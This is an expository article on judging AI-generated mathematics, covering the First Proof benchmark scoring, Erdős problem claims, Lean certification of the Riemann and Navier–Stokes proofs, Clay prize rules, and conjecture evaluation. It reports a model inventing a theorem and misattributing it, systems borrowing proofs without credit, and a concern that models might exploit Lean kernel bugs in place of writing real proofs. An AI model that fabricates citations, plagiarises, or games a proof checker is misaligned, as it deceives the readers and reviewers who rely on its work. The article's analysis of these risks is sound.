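| UCLA Moonshot Harness | $4,799 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | $117 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Momus | $1,014 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

Seventeen of the 39 solutions passed, covering seven of the ten problems. The best verdict on Problems 8 and 10 was major revisions. No system made substantial progress on Problem 4, in metric geometry. Momus may be better than its score suggests, because its developers found signs that technical faults had corrupted at least four of its calls to the model.

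How long a problem had taken people was a poor guide to whether the systems could solve it. Problem 6 had taken its authors four to five months, yet both systems that relied on GPT-5.5 Pro and submitted an answer earned an "essentially flawless" grade. Problem 4 had taken its author about two weeks, at a third of normal working time.

The most impressive solution was to Problem 5, which asked whether a heat equation with random noise has at most one invariant probability measure, a distribution of states that stays the same over time. ProofCouncil proved that it does, using a different method from the authors', and established a stronger intermediate result. All three referees rated the proof essentially flawless.

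ChatGPT 5.5 Pro also presented its answer to Problem 5 as a complete proof. The referees found that it had misquoted a theorem at the decisive step, claiming that a property held everywhere when the theorem guarantees it only almost everywhere. All three recommended rejection. The editors noted that a non-expert would have had trouble isolating the error, so such a reader could easily have accepted the proof.

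According to the editors' summaries, all the referees made the same recommendation for more than half of the solutions. The summaries describe an outright split on only two, and in both cases the board chose the lower verdict. Abouzaid and colleagues don't report a kappa, but the agreement seems much better than between the NeurIPS committees. One reason is that correctness has a ground truth, and another is that many of the failures were blatant. For example, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro answered Problem 4 by inventing a theorem almost identical to the one it had to prove and attributing it to an earlier paper by the problem's author. The referees also worked in the same place and could talk to each other, so their verdicts were not fully independent.

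### The hardest cases

Problem 3 asked about a weighted sum of coin flips. The weights w₁, …, wₘ are non-negative and add up to 1, and each vᵢ is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The question was for which values of p it is always true that

P(w₁v₁ + … + wₘvₘ ≥ p) ≥ p

The human authors had proved the inequality only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶ and suspected that it might hold up to 1/3. ProofCouncil showed that it fails between 1/3 and 1, except at 1/2, and holds when p is 1/k for a whole number k or 2/k for k of at least 6. That leaves most values below 1/3 undecided. ProofCouncil also missed the connection to a famous conjecture that had led the authors to their result. All three referees still recommended minor revisions, because the mathematics was correct and the 2/k result appeared to be new.

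Demanding a complete answer that no human has found would be unfair, but none of the four ratings covers a correct partial answer, so the referees had to decide how much was enough. The board rejected Momus's solution, which proved only the 1/k case, using a known argument without credit, and added a false conjecture. It also rejected ProofCouncil's attempt at Problem 4, which went beyond the existing literature and was open about not reaching the result. Unlike Problem 3, which asked an open-ended question, Problem 4 stated a specific claim to prove.

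The referees debated whether ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 8 deserved rejection or major revisions. It relied on a supposedly known fact, but one of its citations covered only a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees thought the fact was probably true and spent a long time looking for a proof, but agreed that finding one would take substantial work. The board rejected the solution. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution to Problem 10 had a similar weakness, since it cited a paper for its main technical result without showing how the result followed. One referee placed it between major revisions and rejection, and the board gave it major revisions. The line between the two grades was evidently unclear, but neither decision affects the number of passes.

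On Problem 7, all four systems found a valid counterexample. The referees agreed that the UCLA harness's solution would not meet publication standards because it was far too long and used "admissible" throughout without defining it. They assumed that the word referred to a condition in the problem. The argument was correct on that reading, so the solution passed under the floor rule.

Schwartz's Problem 2 was a variant of a question about paper Möbius bands that he had answered in an earlier paper. ProofCouncil adapted parts of that paper line by line without citing it, and even kept its labels. The editors wrote that a journal would probably have rejected such a submission immediately. But a construction in the second half impressed the referees, and the solution passed with minor revisions. The UCLA harness, which borrowed from the same paper without citing it, and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which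 cited it only as background, also passed.

Adapting the paper was a legitimate way to solve the problem. Before the test, Schwartz had written that a system would need either to find its own proof or to recognize his paper as relevant and translate it. He expected that a good graduate student who knew the earlier proof could solve the problem fairly quickly, while someone who didn't know it might need years. The missing citation matters to the score because a referee who didn't know the paper might have credited ProofCouncil with years' worth of original work.

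ProofCouncil's entry for Problem 6 was blank because errors in OpenAI's service outlasted the harness's time limit. Abouzaid and colleagues think it would plausibly have earned an "essentially flawless", because ProofCouncil did at least as well as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on every other problem. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution to Problem 6 came from a separate retry, while ProofCouncil's entry stayed blank. ProofCouncil's score is 6 out of 10 if the blank counts as a failure, 6 out of 9 if the problem is excluded, and 7 out of 10 if ProofCouncil is credited with a success.

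### How the pass rule changes the score

The same verdicts produce very different scores under other scoring rules. The two middle rules in the table below, listed after First Proof's own, use the editors' descriptions of each solution. The journal-style rule fails the three solutions to Problem 2 that borrowed without proper credit and the UCLA solution to Problem 7, which the referees considered unpublishable. The stricter version also fails the partial answer to Problem 3 and two solutions to Problem 1 whose missing citations the editors called egregious.

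| What counts as a pass | ProofCouncil | UCLA | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Momus | Problems passed by any system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything above reject | 7 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 9 |
| First Proof's rule | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 7 |
| Journal-style rule | 5 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| Stricter journal-style rule | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Essentially flawless only | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

ProofCouncil's score ranges from 2 to 7 without any change in the mathematics. A real journal would probably be more lenient about missing citations than the stricter rule, since human authors can add them after review, while the AI systems had only one attempt. Uncredited line-by-line borrowing is more serious, because editors treat it as misconduct.

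The ranking varies less across rules than the scores do. ProofCouncil leads or ties under every rule, but its advantage over ChatGPT 5.5 Pro is small. Abouzaid and colleagues conclude that a harness can improve on its base model at a substantial cost. The evidence is that ProofCouncil passed on Problems 3 and 5, where ChatGPT 5.5 Pro failed, though the pass on Problem 3 was for a partial answer. The UCLA harness cost about 41 times as much as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and passed on the same five problems.

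Press coverage gave a narrower range. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reported that the best model got "six or seven" of the ten questions basically right. ProofCouncil passed six, and would reach seven with credit for the missing Problem 6. That range does not reflect the pass rule, which has a larger effect. Nature reported that the models did not match the problem-solving skills of top mathematicians, but no mathematicians took the test under the same conditions. Each human solution came from people who had chosen the problem themselves and had as long as they needed.

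### The third batch

The third batch, which ran from August to October 2026, used newer models and a different grading system. The problems had proofs of up to 12 pages. About 30 referees again reviewed anonymous solutions. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) reports that they scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, this time on a scale from −1 to 1. A solution counted as correct if it scored at least 0.5 for correctness.

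First Proof (2026) announced the results for the two leading systems and for the only one built on an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the scores for all five systems.

| System | Main models | Correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Astra Pro | 9 |
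| GPT-6 Astra alone | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege, from Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 0 |

At least one system solved each of the ten problems. ProofCouncil again beat the OpenAI model it relied on, but cost $1,888 compared with $36. MerLean did worse than GPT-6 Astra alone, so a harness does not always help.

First Proof says that ProofCouncil solved two more problems than in the second batch, which implies an earlier score of seven, but the board's verdicts gave it six. The release does not explain the difference, though ProofCouncil would have scored seven with credit for the missing Problem 6. Either way, the size of the improvement is uncertain because both the problems and the grading had changed.

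The negative scores were meant to discourage wrong answers. If a correct proof scores 1, a wrong one scores −1 and a blank scores 0, a system whose proof is correct with probability p can expect

expected score = p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

It should therefore submit only if p is above one half. Siege declined to submit on five problems and got three of the other five right. It gets no credit for declining in the headline count, where a blank and a wrong proof both count as "not correct". The incentive to hold back doubtful proofs works only if people also look at the total score.

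Separate scores handle cases like ProofCouncil's Möbius-band proof better than the floor rule did. A correct proof that takes ideas without credit can now score well for correctness and badly for attribution, and readers can decide how much each matters. Counting only solutions that were both correct and adequately cited would lower GPT-6 Astra's headline figure from seven to at most four, because only four of its ten solutions had adequate citations. ProofCouncil would have six or seven, since nine of its solutions were correct and seven had adequate citations. Its writing was weaker, with about a third of its solutions receiving negative average scores for exposition.

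Averaging referees' scores works better for judging exposition than for judging correctness. Suppose two referees find no mistake and score a proof 1, while a third finds a fatal gap. If the third gives −1, the average is 0.33 and the proof fails. If the third gives 0, the average is 0.67 and the proof passes, even though the gap is the same. The referees can avoid this only by discussing the gap and revising their scores.

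After First Proof published the solutions, other developers could test their systems on the problems without recruiting referees. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* tested a system called Ansatz this way, using a second language model to compare Ansatz's results with the published answers. The paper describes these grades as comparisons of statements, not reviews of proofs. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution to Problem 5 of the second batch reached the right conclusion by a faulty argument, so such a comparison would have passed it.

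## Deciding whether an open mathematical problem has been solved

First Proof needed referees because the AI systems wrote their proofs in ordinary prose. A computer can check a proof written in Lean. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. If a model misquoted a theorem, as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro did on First Proof's Problem 5, Lean would reject that step.

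Formal proofs used to be rare because people had to write them by hand. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human labor. In 2026 Anthropic's AI produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Many announcements that AI has solved an open problem now come with Lean code.

People still have to decide whether the formal statement expresses the original problem, whether somebody had already solved it, and how much the answer matters. According to the Lean reference manual, the software can show that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement somebody intended.

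### Whether the formal statement matches the problem

A Lean file contains a statement of the theorem as well as its proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. In ordinary notation, the statement is that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. It looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts the statement as well formed.

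A mistake that makes the coded statement false would do little harm, because nobody could prove that statement. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous. If the code adds a condition that the original problem lacks, an AI system may prove the weaker statement and every checker will accept the proof, but the original problem will still be open.

The code may also cover only part of a paper. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. For about 38 of those (13%), the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who assumed that the Lean code verified the whole paper would be trusting results that Lean had not checked.

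A Lean expert can usually see at a glance whether a short formal statement matches the original, but some statements are very long. The Hodge conjecture takes more than 10,000 lines to state because Lean's standard library lacks many of the necessary definitions. The company Axiom has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The definitions needed to state the theorem take up about 5,600 lines, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

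Buzzard considers the existence of Axiom's proof by far the best evidence that the statement is right. If a definition described the wrong group, the correct group would probably be missing from the list, making the theorem false and impossible to prove. But a proof would not rule out a definition so loose that it allowed extra groups onto the list, because the theorem would then be weaker but still provable.

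### What "open" means for the Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed thousands of problems and offered prize money for some of them. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician in Manchester, began collecting them on a website in 2023. In August 2026 the site had 565 solved problems and 652 open ones, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). Bloom in effect decides whether a problem counts as solved. He also chose the most sensible version of a problem when Erdős's wording was unclear.

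AI companies use the list of Erdős problems as a benchmark, but a problem labeled "open" may already have been solved. In 2025 the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney typed one of the problems into ChatGPT, which pointed him to an existing solution. Scientific American reports that Sawhney and Mark Sellke of OpenAI then used ChatGPT to find lost solutions to nine other problems and partial solutions to 11 more. That October, an OpenAI executive announced on social media that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom objected that the model had found the solutions in existing papers, and that "open" on the site meant only that he knew of no solution.

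Finding these papers was useful because some were hard to recognize as solutions. Google's Gemini found that an offhand remark in a 1981 paper had settled problem 1089, though the paper's author hadn't realized it. But finding an existing solution shows a different ability from proving something new.

The same confusion arose over problem 333 on Christmas morning 2025, when Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate working with Liam Price, posted an AI-generated proof. Barreto believed that a language model had, for the first time, autonomously solved an Erdős problem that no human had solved. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had resolved the problem in a 1977 paper. Claims of a "first" on the site are always provisional, because no search can fully rule out an earlier paper that would refute them.

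### Problems 124 and 728

Problem 124 concerns sums of powers of several whole-number bases d, each at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether, for any such set of bases, every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of their powers, with each power of each base used at most once.

In late November 2025 Aristotle, an AI system from the startup Harmonic, proved in Lean that the answer is yes for a version of the problem that allows the zeroth power of each base, which is 1. A 1996 paper by Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li had posed a harder question that excludes the smallest powers and requires the bases to have no common factor. The second condition is needed because, without the 1s, bases such as 3, 6 and 9 would give only multiples of 3.

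Erdős had later published the easier version as well, so Aristotle did answer one of his questions. Mathematicians who knew the 1996 paper had the harder version in mind. Until the site treated the two versions as separate questions, mathematicians could accept the whole proof and still disagree about whether problem 124 had been solved.

With problem 728, the printed wording made the question trivial. It asks for whole numbers a, b and n such that

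a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!

where a and b are each at least a fixed fraction of n, and a + b exceeds n by more than a constant times log n. Setting a = n makes both sides equal to n! × b!, so the division always works. Erdős and his co-authors can hardly have meant that. Decades later, contributors to the site reconstructed a sensible version, in which a and b must also stay below a fixed fraction of n.

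In January 2026 Barreto and Price solved the reconstructed problem with GPT-5.2 Pro, and Aristotle certified the proof. This time nobody could find an earlier proof. Terence Tao called the result a milestone, as cod1r reports in *Terence Tao on AI Milestone*, but was more interested in how quickly AI could write and rewrite an explanation of the proof. The lack of earlier proofs is weak evidence of the problem's difficulty, because the reconstructed version was new and few people could have tried it.

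### Counting what AI has contributed

Tao started a wiki page to record what AI has done on the Erdős problems. It lists solutions that came mainly from AI separately from joint work with people, literature searches and formal versions of existing proofs. It also distinguishes full from partial solutions and notes when an earlier solution turns up. About 100 problems moved to "solved" with AI help in the months after October 2025, mostly through literature searches.

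These categories prevent some misleading totals. In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind reported that it had run Gemini on 700 problems listed as open, solving four and finding old solutions to nine others. All 13 results count for updating the website, but only four count as original mathematics. In May another DeepMind team announced that its agent had solved 9 of 353 problems. That team included only problems that already had a formal statement, so its success rate may not apply to the rest of the list.

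The categories do not measure importance, so a count of solved problems gives Problem 333 the same weight as the unit distance problem. Problem 333 was a minor question, whereas the unit distance problem, which asks how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane, had been famous since 1946. OpenAI's model solved it in May 2026 by finding a counterexample to Erdős's conjecture. OpenAI published comments from nine leading mathematicians alongside the proof. One of them, Tim Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended the proof to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, "without any hesitation".

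### How the Riemann hypothesis proof was certified

The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, says that all the points where the zeta function equals zero, apart from a known "trivial" set, have real part 1/2. This has deep consequences for the distribution of prime numbers. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, far too many for a referee to read.

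The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the statement and the proof as correct. Mathlib is Lean's shared mathematical library, with more than 700 contributors. The certification followed four criteria from Buzzard's post: the statement is right, the code compiles, the code proves that statement, and the proof is valid.

Experts had already vetted the statement, because it was part of Mathlib. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes it, so it existed well before the proof and nobody could have tailored it to what Alpöge's system could prove. Unlike the usual wording, the statement explicitly excludes the point 1, where the zeta function has no value, because Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere.

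Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors. Code can compile and still prove the wrong thing, for example by declaring the conclusion as an axiom or using an altered copy of the library. Sutherland therefore also confirmed that the five headline theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms and that the Mathlib files matched the official ones byte for byte.

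The community also wrote the hypothesis in a separate file that imports only Mathlib. Two independent programs compared this file with Alpöge's theorem and found that the statements matched. One of them, the comparator tool for Lean, also checks that a proof uses only permitted axioms and that Lean's kernel accepts it. The kernel is the small program that makes the final check of whether a Lean proof is valid.

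The remaining risk was a bug in the kernel. In 2026 AI models became very good at finding such bugs, and some people worried that a model might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, had not seen an AI agent do this unasked, but built a checker, con-leche, partly because of this worry. Con-leche and a similar program, con-ron, come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. Both accepted Alpöge's proof, as did Lean's kernel and several checkers that other people wrote in different programming languages. They checked an exported copy of the proof that could not run code, so nothing hidden in the source files could interfere.

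These checkers resemble a panel of graders, but they are much less likely than several AI judges to make the same errors, because different people wrote them in different ways. Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, a tool from the company whose model had found the proof. This matters little because others reproduced the results without relying on his run.

### Whether a proof needs to be understood

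A few hours before the certification, the Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) objected that no human could claim to understand the proof or take responsibility for it, and that no mathematician could confirm with full certainty that it was correct. The certification answers the last objection as fully as checking can, and more fully than ordinary refereeing does. Neither the certification nor further checking would answer the other objections, because the association values clarity and accountability as well as validity.

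Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, treats understanding as a matter of degree, ranking three new results by how well "digested" they were. A proof about the Euler equations of fluid flow came first because people could read it. One about the related Navier–Stokes equations was "technically human-readable" but still needed to be written up properly. The Riemann proof came last because it existed only in Lean. People had already begun trying to extract its strategy from the code. Tao expected this to take some time, but noted that they could at least ask the proof's human author for help.

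### Which Navier–Stokes problem OpenAI solved

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water move. For a fluid with velocity u, pressure p and viscosity ν, they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f, with ∇·u = 0

where f is an outside force, such as stirring. The second equation says that the fluid cannot be compressed. The Clay Mathematics Institute, a US foundation, offers $1 million for settling whether smooth solutions always exist in three dimensions or can "blow up", with the velocity becoming infinite in a finite time.

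Charles Fefferman wrote the official description, which appears in Clay Mathematics Institute's *The Millennium Prize Problems*. A solver can prove any one of four statements:

| Statement | Where the fluid is | Outside force | What to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Infinite space | None | Smooth solutions always exist |
| B | A repeating box | None | Smooth solutions always exist |
| C | Infinite space | Solver may choose a smooth one | Some case has no lasting smooth solution |
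| D | A repeating box | Solver may choose a smooth one | Some case has no lasting smooth solution |

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents had found a blowup in the Navier-Stokes equations with a smooth outside force. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that a Lean check supported the result. It fits the wording of C and D, the breakdown statements in the Clay problem, but many mathematicians mainly wanted to know whether a fluid can blow up without an outside force. Scientific American called forcing the "often-ignored piece of the Clay problem", and Howlett (2026), in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, wrote that the proof seemed eligible for the prize, but through a controversial loophole.

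The four statements allow this because C is not the opposite of A. A fluid might always stay smooth when no force acts on it, even if a carefully chosen force can make it blow up. OpenAI's proof therefore met the official criterion but left open whether a fluid can blow up without a force.

On November 20 Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster released a proof of blowup without a force, also produced with heavy use of AI and accompanied by a Lean version. Such a proof still satisfies the breakdown statement, because a force of zero is smooth, and it also refutes the matching existence statement. Anyone who thought the September result had missed the point could accept this one. The earlier dispute was about wording, like the disputes over the Olympiad contracts, and did not depend on finding a mistake in OpenAI's proof.

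### How the Clay Institute decides

The institute does not have to accept the mathematicians' verdict or the computer's. Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) set out a slow procedure, in a text that its directors approved in 2018:

1. A solution has to appear in a qualifying outlet, normally a refereed mathematics journal of worldwide repute. The institute doesn't accept direct submissions.
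2. At least two years have to pass after publication, while mathematicians examine the solution.
3. The solution has to gain general acceptance among mathematicians. The institute may consider papers, conferences and awards that discuss or recognize it.
4. The institute decides whether the solution deserves detailed consideration. If so, it appoints a committee of at least three people, including at least two experts in the field.
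5. The committee reports, and the institute decides whether to award the prize.

The waiting period starts at publication. Even if a journal had published OpenAI's proof in the month of its announcement, the institute could not have awarded a prize before September 2028.

The institute has discretion at almost every step. It decides what counts as general acceptance and whether a solution answers the official description. Its decisions are final, it doesn't have to explain them, and its deliberations normally stay secret for 50 years. This protects the committee from pressure, but outsiders can't tell whether a refusal was due to an error in the proof, an interpretation of the problem or a dispute over credit.

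The wording of the rules favors the September proof. A solution must address the specific questions in the official description, and papers that deal only with closely related questions do not qualify. The rules also address some loopholes by providing that the institute may give a small award instead of the full prize if a counterexample shows that a problem survives once someone reformulates it or removes a special case. But that clause does not cover Navier–Stokes or P versus NP, for which a resolution in either direction goes through the standard procedure. The institute could still refuse the prize, since it alone interprets the rules.

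Credit could be harder to settle. The institute looks closely at whether a solution depends crucially on earlier published insights, and it can include the people who had them in the award. *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* (Tao, 2026) describes recent work by Alpöge and Buckmaster on forced blowup in related equations. That work built on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI turned to forcing after hearing about his work with Alpöge. Live Science reported in September that OpenAI denies having seen that work. The rules provide for prizes to people and do not mention AI systems, so the institute would also have to decide who solved a problem that thousands of agents worked on.

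The Riemann proof tests a different part of the procedure. The rules expect experts to have reviewed and verified the published paper, and a Lean library isn't a journal article. The institute can relax its conditions for journals if experts it chooses advise that a published solution is likely to be correct. The Lean certification alone doesn't meet that condition, because the institute didn't choose the people who did it. The institute could also decide that mathematicians' confidence in the Lean checks amounts to general acceptance, because the rules never explicitly require anyone to understand the proof.

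So far, the Clay Mathematics Institute seems to want more than a formally verified proof. Its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) said in September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and called the evaluation "deliberately unhurried". In December, its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) acknowledged that the institute's rules were written when formal verification was far less developed. The update described the Riemann proof as formally verified but still on the way to "the required state of rigorous human understanding", and linked acceptance to that understanding. The institute can thus treat the theorem as proved and still withhold the prize until people can explain why it is true.

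### When the answer key is wrong

Graders can also reject a correct answer because the official one is wrong. This can happen even when every question has a definite final answer, as in a set of physics calculations.

As AI systems improve, mistakes in the answer key account for a larger share of their apparent failures. Suppose three of 50 official answers are wrong. A perfect system would score 47 and could rank below a weaker one that repeated all three mistakes and scored 50.

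Organizers usually find mistakes in an answer key by rechecking the questions where a system's answer differs from the key. This can only raise the system's score, because they don't recheck answers that match. If a system and a physicist both omit the same factor of two, the error stays in the key and the system keeps its point. Rechecking a random sample of the matching answers would show how often this happens.

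## Judging whether a conjecture is interesting

A conjecture is a mathematical statement proposed as true without a proof. Conjectures are harder to grade than proofs because whether a conjecture is true doesn't determine whether it is interesting. For example, n² + n is even for every whole number n, but the proof takes one line and leads to no further results. Erdős's unit distance conjecture was false, but its refutation brought in methods from algebraic number theory that specialists in such problems had rarely used.

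A conjecture's worth often becomes clear only through later work. In June 2026 First Proof's organizers, Abouzaid and colleagues, wrote that they "do not have concrete proposals" for measuring whether AI systems can produce interesting conjectures. The need for a measure is older than language models, because computers have long been able to generate more statements than anyone can read. *Advancements in Research Mathematics through AI* (2023) asks which of a million machine-generated relations should be called conjectures.

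### How Graffiti filtered its conjectures

Siemion Fajtlowicz, a mathematician at the University of Houston, wrote the program Graffiti in the mid-1980s. It proposes inequalities between numerical properties of graphs, which are networks of points (vertices) joined by lines (edges). DeLaVina writes in *Some History of the Development of Graffiti* that Fajtlowicz mainly wanted to understand what makes a good conjecture.

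His best-known answer was a filter called the Dalmatian heuristic. *The Optimist* (2024) quotes his description of it. For a proposed upper bound on some property, the program works as follows:

1. It looks through its stored graphs for one where the new bound is lower than every earlier bound on the same property. If there is none, it rejects the proposal as uninformative.
2. It checks that the bound holds for every stored graph.
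3. It applies any other filters.
4. It adds the bound to its list and removes earlier bounds that have become less informative. It keeps these in reserve in case somebody refutes the new one.

The code of TxGraffiti, a modern successor, contains the same two central tests.

A small example uses the independence number, the size of the largest set of vertices with no edges between them. A vertex's degree is its number of edges. The matching number is the size of the largest set of edges in which no two share a vertex.

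| Stored graph | Independence number | Bound A: vertices − smallest degree | Bound B: vertices − matching number | Bound C: largest degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Path of four vertices | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Star with three arms | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Ring of five vertices | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Suppose the list contains only bound A. Bound B holds for all four graphs and gives 2 instead of 3 for the path, so the program accepts it. Bound A stays because it is better for the triangle. Suppose the next proposal is the number of vertices minus 1, which gives 2, 3, 3 and 4. This bound is true for every graph with an edge, but the program rejects it because it doesn't beat both A and B on any of the four graphs.

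Bound C also holds for all four graphs and gives 2 instead of 3 for the ring, so the program accepts it. Bound B is no longer the best on any graph, so the program moves it to the reserve, even though B is a theorem and C is false. C fails for a path of five vertices, which has an independence number of 3 and a largest degree of 2. Once somebody adds that path to the store, B can return.

Neither test requires taste, but both check only whether a bound adds information about the stored graphs, so a clumsy formula that happened to fit the ring would also pass. People use taste earlier, when they choose which graphs to store and which properties to compare. *The Optimist* reports that the heuristic was especially useful for properties that researchers were already studying.

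### What mathematicians did with the output

By DeLaVina's count, Graffiti's conjectures inspired about eighty papers and parts of five PhD theses. The authors included Erdős, László Lovász, Noga Alon and Fan Chung. They had plenty of other problems to work on, so their attention is good evidence that at least some of the conjectures were interesting.

The count is harder to interpret as a score, because it doesn't show how many conjectures nobody worked on and it gives a refutation the same weight as a proof. A conjecture that a routine computer search refutes may still lead to a publication. In *A Computational Attack on the Conjectures of Graffiti*, Brewster and Dinneen tested over 200 of the conjectures on every graph with ten or fewer vertices, found counterexamples to several, and proved a few.

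Uptake also depends on who hears about the work. Larson and Van Cleemput rebuilt the Dalmatian heuristic about thirty years later in *Automated Conjecturing I*. They called it "useful but little-known" and noted that the journal *Artificial Intelligence* had never referred to it. So the program was almost unknown to AI researchers, even though leading graph theorists knew it well.

Neglect is weak evidence that a conjecture is dull. *OEIS Open* (2026) takes its open conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, where anyone can read them, and says most have probably received little attention. For 47% of the conjectures, the entry for the underlying sequence lists no links or references. Waiting to see whether other mathematicians take up a conjecture also takes too long to help someone decide which of this week's thousand machine-made conjectures to read.

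### The Ramanujan Machine

*The Ramanujan Machine* (2019) describes software that searches for formulas for constants such as π and e by comparing numerical values. Most of the formulas it finds are continued fractions, in which each denominator contains another fraction. After the announcement, people argued about how many of the formulas were new and how many were deep. Critics objected that some were already known and others followed easily from classical results.

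The paper itself labels some formulas "known" and others "new and unproven". Like "open" on the Erdős site, "new" can only mean that nobody has yet found an earlier source. Depth is harder to label. *Ramanujan in Computing Technology* (2021) calls one of the machine's formulas for e elegant:

e = 3 − 1/(4 − 2/(5 − 3/(6 − 4/(7 − …))))

If a reader cuts the fraction off after n steps, its value is

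1 + 1 + 1/2! + … + 1/(n + 1)! + 1/((n + 1) × (n + 1)!)

For n = 1, both expressions give 2.75. The last term approaches zero as n grows, and the rest is the textbook series for e. A student could prove the formula by induction, so it is a pretty way of rewriting something familiar.

Other formulas had no proof in 2021, including one for the logarithm of 2 and most of those for Catalan's constant, another number that appears in many sums. But a formula may lack a proof only because few people have tried to find one. Mathematicians would care more about a formula for Catalan's constant if it helped to prove that the constant is irrational, which was also unproven in 2021. One of the fractions marked "known" is closely tied to Roger Apéry's 1978 proof that another constant, ζ(3), is irrational. Critics and defenders could search the literature to settle whether a formula was new, but even if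 they agreed on every date and proof, they could still disagree about how deep the formula was.

### The Birch test

Yang-Hui He (2026), in *Calabi-Yau at 50*, recalls how a group of mathematicians and physicists proposed a general standard, half-jokingly, at a 2023 program in Cambridge. They named it after Bryan Birch, whose recorded lecture they had watched there. In the 1960s, Birch and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer had used computer calculations to arrive at a conjecture that became one of the Millennium Prize problems. The Birch test asks that a discovery by AI be:

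- automatic, meaning that the AI generates it without human intervention;
- interpretable, meaning that it is concrete enough to state as a conjecture;
- non-trivial, meaning that it is hard and interesting enough for mathematicians to work on.

Yang-Hui He says that no major AI conjecture has passed yet. The one that came closest arose from the "murmurations" that he and three colleagues found in data on elliptic curves, a kind of equation central to number theory. When they averaged certain numbers over many curves, the plot resembled a flock of starlings. Number theorists are still working on the resulting conjecture, but it fails the first condition because the team steered the search.

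Interpretability takes the least taste to judge. A neural network that accurately predicts a geometric property, but gives no statement for anyone to prove, clearly fails this criterion. *A Triumvirate of AI Driven Theoretical Discovery* (2024) gives a stricter version, which requires that a mathematician be unable to tell the conjecture from a colleague's. Organizers could test that by blind review.

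Graders can check whether a system was automatic if they agree on a definition and have complete logs. *Mathematics* (2025) forbids people from choosing the data, the literature or the algorithm, which would disqualify almost any existing system. Under a looser definition, Graffiti might count as automatic even though Fajtlowicz designed its filters. It also produced precise statements that leading mathematicians worked on. Whether any AI has passed the Birch test therefore depends partly on how graders interpret "automatic" and "major".

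Non-triviality combines difficulty with interest. Yang-Hui He thinks Google DeepMind's work on knots, in which a neural network pointed mathematicians to a new relation, fails this condition because the authors could prove the result themselves. A quick proof is evidence that a conjecture was easy, but an easy theorem can still be interesting.

Epoch AI's collection of open problems, part of its FrontierMath benchmark, suggests how loosely the two are related. Proposers and referees graded each problem's importance in advance. As Yang-Hui He reports, AI systems, alone or with people, had solved these numbers by autumn 2026:

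| Importance | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | 22 | 6 |
| Solid result | 18 | 2 |
| Major advance | 6 | 1 |
| Breakthrough | 3 | 1 |

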